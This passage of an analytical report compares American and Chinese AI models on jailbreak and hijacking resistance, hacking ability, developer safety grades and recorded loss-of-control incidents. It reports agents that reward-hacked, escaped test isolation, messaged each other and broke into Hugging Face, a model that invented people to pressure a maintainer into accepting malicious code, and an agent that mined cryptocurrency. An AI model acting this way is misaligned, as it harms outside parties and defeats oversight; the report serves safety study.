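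Two models from the same Chinese company can also differ greatly in safety. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 0.33 percent of dangerous requests when the testers asked directly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for difficult reasoning, gave harmful answers to 11.67 percent of direct requests, about 35 times as many, and to 45.33 percent under jailbreaks. Nationality can't explain the difference between the two models, since they have the same developer and government.

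### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

By spring 2026 DeepSeek had a newer model, V4 Pro, but it was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The model refused every direct request for help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but complied with 98 to 100 percent of them under each of three simple attacks. One attack was a jailbreak written for V3.2 that was already circulating on social media. It worked without changes, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the flaw it exploited.

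CAISI (2026) evaluated the same model that spring but published results only on its capability and cost. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking also had no results on hijacking or jailbreaks. So buyers can't find security results for these two leading Chinese models in the American government's public reports.

CAISI examined GLM-5.2 much more fully in July. To test for hijacking, it used a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It picked the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of attacker task and hiding place, then tried that attack on new scenarios. GLM-5.2 resisted every attempt. CAISI then used a program to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

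The tailored attacks better show what a determined criminal could do. In earlier research, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks from previous tests well, but that attacks designed for the new version worked far more often. Z.ai could likewise have trained GLM-5.2 on the public attacks. Resisting those attacks is still useful, because many criminals use whatever they find online.

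GLM-5.2 did less well at withholding help from attackers, although the result depended on how they asked. It refused most of the 30 cyber requests in which CAISI clearly stated a malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in 10 tasks in which an agent had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (CAISI). Those tasks stated no malicious purpose, and a security researcher might ask for the same thing, so a criminal could get help by not explaining what it was for. Ten tasks is a small sample, though. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6 percent of the time.

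In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models in the test but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows weak refusals but not how much the answers would help someone make a pathogen.

The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

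Claude's refusals would have hindered a defender as much as an attacker. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help contain a 2026 break-in by an agent built with OpenAI's models. Leading American models had failed at the job, and their guardrails had hindered defensive work, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. Most safeguard tests don't measure this drawback of a high refusal rate.

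Kimi K3 was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly in July. The testers had it try to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. With only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 9 percent, still far below the strongest models' 49 percent.

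The testers also gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this (UK AISI and CAISI). Moonshot has since published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computers can now run it (TechInformed).

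### A capability gap of a few months

Kimi K3's lower scores make it less dangerous than the best American models, but that gap will last only until later Chinese models catch up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that, on 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

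UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use a leading closed model to find and repair flaws before an open model with similar abilities reaches criminals. The estimate covers models released before Kimi K3 and doesn't show whether Chinese developers will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Chinese models are also cheaper to use for attacks. At list prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could try 71 times with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek's failures were random, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. DeepSeek's safeguards would hardly slow the attacker down, since UK AISI got past its occasional refusals on the short tasks by asking again.

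### American models that fail the same tests

Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four American closed models for FAR.AI in July 2026. They used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts put together, covering chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one area. The table comes from their *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

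| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert attacks on Grok worked as universal jailbreaks. All four models are American and closed, so the difference between them must come from what each company did. Timm and colleagues write that developers could have prevented the failures with publicly described defenses that competitors already use. A newer model also doesn't always fix an older one's faults. The ten universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model.

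It may still be possible to jailbreak Claude and GPT despite their clean results. If one in a thousand random attacks works, a test of 1,000 attacks still has a 37 percent chance of finding none that do. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and such attacks are often stronger.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found a similar spread among 15 closed models. Attacks over several turns worked 25 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 73 percent on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate by 45 percentage points, a bigger difference than the 20-point gap between Chinese and American models in Cisco's earlier test.

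In some tests, a Chinese model scores highest. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, with each service's own filters left on. On a scale where 100 means resisting every jailbreak, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 98 to 99, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 92, and GPT-5 scored 90. Gemini 3 scored 70 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 52. Most of the jailbreaks in the test had been public for years, so Alibaba may have trained its models to resist them, but OpenAI could have done the same and its models still scored lower.

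CAISI's DeepSeek summary didn't settle whether the company's models did poorly because they are open-weight. In these scores, an American open-weight model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed flagship and far better than R1, so openness alone can't explain DeepSeek's poor results.

### Filters, dates and testers

Most leading American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of danger. Published weights include only the trained refusals. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with both kinds of protection and GLM-5.2 with only the trained refusals. It ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and noted that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results.

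This is a sensible way to compare what a customer gets from Claude online with what a company gets when it downloads GLM-5.2. But it is weak evidence that Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because Anthropic's filters may account for some of the refusals. A tester would have to switch off the American filters and measure refusals again to compare the training. CAISI and UK AISI switched them off when they tested Kimi K3, but only to compare hacking ability, and they reported no comparison of how often the unfiltered American models refused.

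TechRepublic wrote that CAISI ran all the models in the 2025 DeepSeek test from their weights, but that can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are secret. American filters may therefore have widened the gap in that test too. A lack of filters doesn't excuse DeepSeek's later results, though, because Struppek and colleagues attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added its own filters.

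Comparing models released at different times can also mislead. CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared R1, released in January, with GPT-5, released in August. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week as CAISI's report. A Chinese model that looks worse than a new American one may be no worse than an American model of similar ability released six months earlier. But age can't explain why V4 Pro still failed in 2026 or why Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Claude Fable 5.

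The link between a model's ability and its risk of being hijacked is less clear. A less capable agent might follow a malicious instruction because it can't identify the source, or it might lack the ability to carry the instruction out. In a public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Some models were much more robust than others, but the more capable models weren't always safer, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. A buyer of a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks that criminals developed against a more robust one.

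American developers also get help from the organizations that test them. CAISI found an attack that hijacked one of OpenAI's agents about half the time and let the attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI has described this as part of its work with CAISI and UK AISI. Private warnings like this let a company fix a flaw before anyone publishes a score, which makes its products safer. But they also mean that CAISI's comparisons partly reflect the help it has given American developers.

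The testers' national loyalties probably don't explain the main results. Researchers from Shanghai ranked GPT-5.2 first, researchers in Qatar found Qwen3.5 better than GPT-5 at resisting jailbreaks, and an American agency reported that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's R1 did badly in tests by Cisco, CAISI and the Qatar institute. CAISI's mandate suggests that national interest has more effect on which models get a public report than on the results.

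### Removing the safeguards altogether

A good jailbreak score on an open-weight model offers limited protection because users can strip out the model's refusals. The House chairmen put the cost of removing most refusals from a Zhipu model at $4,400. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI did something similar to its own gpt-oss, training it to be as useful as possible for dangerous tasks. On biology tests, the retrained model did about as well as, or marginally better than, the best existing open models. The comparison included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

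An attacker willing to do that much work would therefore have gained little by choosing a Chinese model over an American one. The retrained gpt-oss still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3. The safeguards on gpt-oss could be removed, but OpenAI limited the danger by publishing a model of modest ability.

Built-in safeguards are still useful to businesses. A guest who wants to misuse Airbnb's assistant can type prompts but can't retrain Qwen, so Airbnb benefits if the model resists jailbreaks and hijacking. Businesses like Airbnb can also choose a model that has been retrained for safety, such as DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 made by Huawei and Zhejiang University. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats, according to TechRepublic. If that is even roughly true, R1 was weak because DeepSeek didn't do training that it could have done.

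### Company, openness, capability or country

Stanford University's HELM project scores models on how they handle risky requests, with 1 as the best score. The table below uses results that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) compiled in November 2025.

| American model | Score | Chinese model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 0.93 | Alibaba Qwen3 235B | 0.79 |
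| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | | |
| xAI Grok-4 | 0.40 | | |

The American average is 0.74 and the Chinese average is 0.61, a gap of 0.13. The gap between the best and worst American models is 0.53, about four times as large. Comparing R1 only with Claude and GPT-5 gives a gap of 0.44, while comparing it only with Gemini and Grok gives a gap of 0.09. Much of the apparent difference between the countries therefore depends on which American companies the tester picks, and CAISI picked the two best. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Grok-4 also scored below R1, by 0.40 to 0.47 (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025)).

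Resistance to jailbreaks depends mostly on the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually resist them better than all others, including those from other American companies. DeepSeek's models are usually near the bottom, often with xAI's, while Alibaba's results range from very poor in Cisco's tests of long conversations to excellent in testing in Qatar. In July 2026, the security company F5 also found substantial variation among Chinese open-weight models. Resistance to hijacking seems to vary in a similar way, since GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other Chinese models did, but fewer tests cover hijacking.

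Distillation may explain some of the weakness. Deniz and colleagues found that distillation cut the robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 when the new model did not then learn from its own outputs. A Chinese developer that copied an American model this way could gain its abilities without its resistance to attack. Nobody has shown that this happened at DeepSeek or Moonshot. An American company that distilled its own large model this way would have the same problem.

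A company that releases a model's weights cannot monitor everyone who uses the model, ban them or withdraw it. This is as true of gpt-oss as of Kimi K3. It is currently a bigger problem with Chinese models because Chinese companies publish the most capable open weights, though a change in Alibaba's or OpenAI's business plans could change that.

More capable models are better at hacking. A model's country of origin matters indirectly, because American models are ahead partly due to American companies having more chips. The best American models are therefore more dangerous in the wrong hands than the best Chinese ones, and their developers have more reason to guard them.

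Two weaknesses are more likely to be specific to Chinese models. The first is that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts touched on politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike found that the rate of severe flaws rose by up to 50 percent in relative terms, so if R1 normally put a severe flaw in 20 programs out of 100, it would do so in up to 30. The likely cause is political training, which Chinese rules encourage. American models might have their own triggers that nobody has looked for.

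The other is biology, where CAISI found that all the Chinese models in its GLM-5.2 assessment answered more sensitive questions than the American ones did. This is the most consistent gap between the countries in these tests, and the one that could do the most harm. But the Chinese models were all open and had no added filters, while the American ones were all closed and had them. Testing gpt-oss, an open American model, on the same questions would show how much of the gap is due to country rather than to these differences. It would also help to run Timm and colleagues' attacks on the services that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai host themselves.

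## Loss of control: model tests and recorded incidents

American models could pose a greater risk of loss of control than DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek usually does worse than OpenAI and Anthropic in jailbreak tests. A model that acts against its operators' intentions can do little harm unless it is also good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers or working for hours without supervision. The best models at these tasks are American, and their agents are getting more independent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, showing that the length of task an agent can finish with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months.

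Loss of control can also happen earlier than misuse. A criminal usually has to wait until a company releases a model, but a model can act against its developer's intentions during training, when keeping the weights secret offers no protection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly concerned by December that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

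More capable models don't necessarily misbehave more often. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether agents broke the rules of a hacking exercise or went beyond its scope. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the more capable ones didn't try more often. The institute thinks that how a developer trains a model has a large effect on how often it tries to cheat.

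An agent's ability matters more for what happens after it starts breaking rules than for whether it starts, so a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous, as Anthropic said of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, the social enterprise in Beijing, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitor in 2025 and regularly publishes the results. The Monitor tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, benchmarks give a model one score for capability and another for safety. The Monitor combines the two into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. Unlike the simple risk formula given earlier, the index leaves out exposure.

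The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, described how the indices of several model families had changed over the previous year.

| Model family | Developer's country | Change in risk index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | United States | Low and stable in all four areas |
| Grok | United States | Sharp rise in loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | China | Early rise, then a fall, in hacking, biology and chemistry |
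| Hunyuan, from Tencent | China | Steep rise in biology |

The highest index for loss of control rose by 50 percent in that year, more than in any of the other three areas. The model family that stood out for loss-of-control risk was American, as were the two families with the most consistent records of low risk. As with jailbreaks, risk seems to have depended more on the company than on the country.

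Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety on loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that a developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, but it's harder to train a model against shortcuts nobody has thought of yet.

In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of its Monitor, launched on July 19, may include harder tests or calculate the index differently, so part of the increase could come from changes in method.

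Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has some reason to favor Chinese models, but it gave its best results to American ones, which makes its 2025 ranking more believable. The choice of tests is a bigger problem than possible bias. One test, MASK, measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 percent scored below 50. A low score is a useful warning because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or actions, but a model can pass a short honesty test and still break the rules many hours into a difficult job.

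Outside testers also can't measure models that companies haven't released. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers, although the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in 2025.

### The red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tested some of the relevant behavior more directly. It also wrote a framework with Concordia AI that sets two thresholds for each risk. Under the framework, if a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen protections and control the release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk comes down.

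*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of 18 models from the United States, China and France. The self-replication test measured whether an agent could copy its own weights and software to another machine and run the copy without human help. The *sandbagging* test checked whether models deliberately did badly to hide what they could do.

No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and for deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, crossed it. Both countries build reasoning models. The tests covered models available by July 10, 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, so they provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

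A second edition followed in February 2026. Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, including GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2 but no DeepSeek models. They made the self-replication test harder by giving the agent limited resources and repeatedly threatening to shut it down.

The researchers also found that dishonesty can arise by accident. When they mixed flawed examples into a model's training data, 1 to 5 percent was enough to make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects. In another experiment, agents that kept memories and built their own tools picked up unsafe habits, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Neither problem depends on the developer's nationality. A company in Hangzhou or San Francisco could easily let that many bad examples into its training data.

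The laboratory and Concordia AI share a framework, so their findings aren't fully independent. They also tested models in test environments they had designed. The incidents of July 2026 involved agents that got out of such environments or had access to the real internet from the start.

### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of the best-known case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It ran them on isolated computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the most they could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

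Agents that got stuck on these tasks got around the isolation, reached the internet and left messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Their search for the answers led them to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

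No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, which suggests that they were trying to finish an assignment. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in therefore didn't improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized," and then considered the goal it still had to reach.

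This was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. The agents later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

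Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own. By the time OpenAI's staff contacted the company, it had begun to contain the attack "with their own open-source models," according to OpenAI's first statement, on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). Xiao writes that an open model from Z.ai helped, which fits the earlier report about GLM-5.2.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. If the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured holds, an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, could match the July agents between November 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI's security team eventually noticed what its agents were doing, but a small company running such a model in-house might have nobody monitoring it.

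### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

On July 28, 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. The institute had been running seven models on simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Some agents had used this access to act against real people and organizations. The table uses counts from UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

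| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

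The test had flaws that made bad behavior more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The institute also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

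Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. The institute didn't name the other five models, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese models behaved better. Even if some of the five were Chinese, the five averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in a fifth of its runs would have a 13 percent chance of not overstepping in any of nine.

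Anthropic has described four more incidents during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

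Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures but later withdrew that judgment. Because it had an interest in the milder description, the withdrawal is fairly strong evidence against it.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case, the newer models first stated that the environment was simulated. Because it was a simulation, their behavior on the real internet could be better or worse. Still, the drop suggests that developers can reduce this tendency in newer models, which would mean that the danger depends on how a model is developed.

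### Incidents with Chinese models

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical paper from a team linked to Alibaba, describes an incident with a Chinese agent named ROME. During training, ROME opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud firewall raised the alarm, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. ROME did less damage than the OpenAI agents, but like them, it took resources and reached outside its assigned environment without being told to. The team reported the incident in a short passage of a long paper about training methods, where few journalists would look for it.

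Kimi K3 may be another case. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses agents that have escaped sandboxes, the isolated environments in which testers run them, and The Korea Times tagged the column with the keyword "Moonshot AI Kimi K3 sandbox breach." The keyword doesn't establish how far Kimi K3 got, who was testing it or whether it affected anyone outside, so it isn't enough to support a comparison with the OpenAI incident, which has a dated timeline.

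DeepSeek has developed methods for dealing with reward hacking by agents, the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in. Concordia AI's newsletter covered these methods in October 2026. The work suggests that DeepSeek's own agents sometimes cheat, since the company would otherwise have little reason to develop such methods.

### Why a clean record may mean little scrutiny

Most of these incidents came to light because somebody was monitoring a system or searching its records.

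| Incident | How it came to light | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | UK AISI's security monitoring | UK AISI |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Anthropic searched old records in August | Anthropic |
| ROME | Alibaba's cloud firewall | The team that trained it |

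The Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of test runs and found three other incidents, but it missed some runs with internet access. It found this fourth one while collecting material for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A company that did none of this work would have reported no incidents, even if its models had behaved as Claude did.

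Suppose two developers each have four incidents in a year. One searches carefully and has a 90 percent chance of finding each incident, so it will probably report three or four. The other hardly looks and has a 5 percent chance of finding each one, which gives it an 81 percent chance of finding none. It could then honestly report no known incidents, and a buyer who compared the two records would choose it over the more careful developer.

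Victims can make up for some of this by disclosing incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did when it reported the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. If OpenAI had not disclosed the link, the source of the attack might have remained unknown.

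American companies also let outsiders look more closely. METR studied internal models at four of them, and it is now investigating Anthropic's incidents with access to staff and confidential information. The Future of Life Institute has to grade developers largely on what they publish. A lack of openness isn't limited to Chinese companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, but neither did America's xAI or France's Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

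Chinese developers may have an extra reason to stay silent. Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. A company that announced a runaway agent would support those warnings. But Chinese policymakers are preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Anthropic has the opposite incentive, since it wants frontier developers to slow down together and cites its own incidents in support.

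The list of Chinese incidents may also be shorter partly because fewer incidents happened. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking in July, and a weaker agent is less likely to escape its sandbox. Chinese companies have fewer chips and may run fewer agents. The public record can't show how much of the difference comes from weaker models and how much from less searching for incidents or less publishing of them.

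### Data that would settle the ranking

A fair comparison would put American and Chinese models through the same long tasks on a simulated internet, with the companies' extra filters switched off. Some tasks should have no permitted solution, because the worst behavior has appeared in such tasks. The testers would count how often each model broke the rules and separately assess how much damage it could have done. They would need about 200 runs of each model to distinguish one that breaks the rules 20 percent of the time from one that breaks them 10 percent of the time.

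UK AISI could name the other five models in its July test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already gives models from both countries the same tests, and could add Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution. According to ChinAI, CAICT planned to test models in June and July 2026 and then publicize the results. Those results would be more useful than its anonymous grades from 2025 if CAICT named the models and included long tasks.

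Tests of public models would still miss the models inside companies, where the Hugging Face break-in began. To test those, METR or a similar organization would need the same access at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot that METR has had at OpenAI and Anthropic. Incident counts could be compared between the two countries only if companies in both searched their records in the same way and reported how many hours their agents had run, because a company with more incidents may still have a lower rate per hour.

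Without such data, nobody can say whether American or Chinese models are more prone to escape control, only that the leading American companies' unreleased models could have done the most harm in 2026.

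## What developers do about safety and what governments require

Outsiders cannot yet test unreleased models, so they depend on developers to take precautions and on governments to require them. Companies and governments in both countries publish at least some of their safety rules, so the rules are easier to compare than incident records.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report problems. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the grades within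 each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. The table also shows the grades in two of the six areas.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- |
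| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

No company did well, and the highest grade, Anthropic's, is only a C+. The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, counting Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it. But the American scores vary widely. Three of the companies score above 2, while the other two, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, just 0.25 more than the Chinese companies. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba, and it is 2.01 points behind Anthropic, almost twice the gap between the national averages. The three Chinese companies are all near the bottom, within 0.41 points of one another.

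A French company got the lowest score, although the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI laws. Evidently, a developer's home government doesn't determine how careful the developer is.

Converting the letter grades back into points shows where the national gap comes from. The results are approximate because the letters are rounded.

| Area | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
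|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

American and Chinese companies score almost the same on current harms, which covers test results and real incidents rather than policies and commitments. Most of the overall gap comes from the precautions that companies document. American companies may still do better on harms than this near tie suggests, because American courts and reporters are good at exposing harms that reviewers might never hear about if they happened at a Chinese company. For example, reviewers marked xAI down because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

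### What the grades leave out

A company that tests its model for help with biological weapons and publishes nothing gets the same grade as one that never ran the test. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Answering its survey is also one of the 37 indicators, which lowered the scores of the four companies that didn't answer. Not answering can't fully explain their scores, though, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which didn't.

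Several indicators reflect Western expectations. Companies earn credit for signing the EU's code of practice, reporting to a G7 scheme and publishing a whistleblower policy. A company that answers mainly to regulators in Beijing has less reason to do any of these. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled, which measures agreement with the institute's own cause as much as care. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, in Beijing.

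To reduce this bias, the institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each area. It then wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment. One reviewer called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity." That criticism is fair for a company that expects to build highly advanced AI, but a legally required test protects customers as well as a voluntary one.

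Mistral raised another objection, telling Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build the safety controls they need. DeepSeek and Z.ai could make the same argument. It holds for filters, which a hotel and a hospital might want to set differently, but not for risk assessment, because an open-weight developer can still test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it and report the results.

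The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic or the changes Chinese developers made in the second half of the year.

### American promises to pause

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. When the institute collected its evidence, all five American companies had one and none of the three Chinese companies did.

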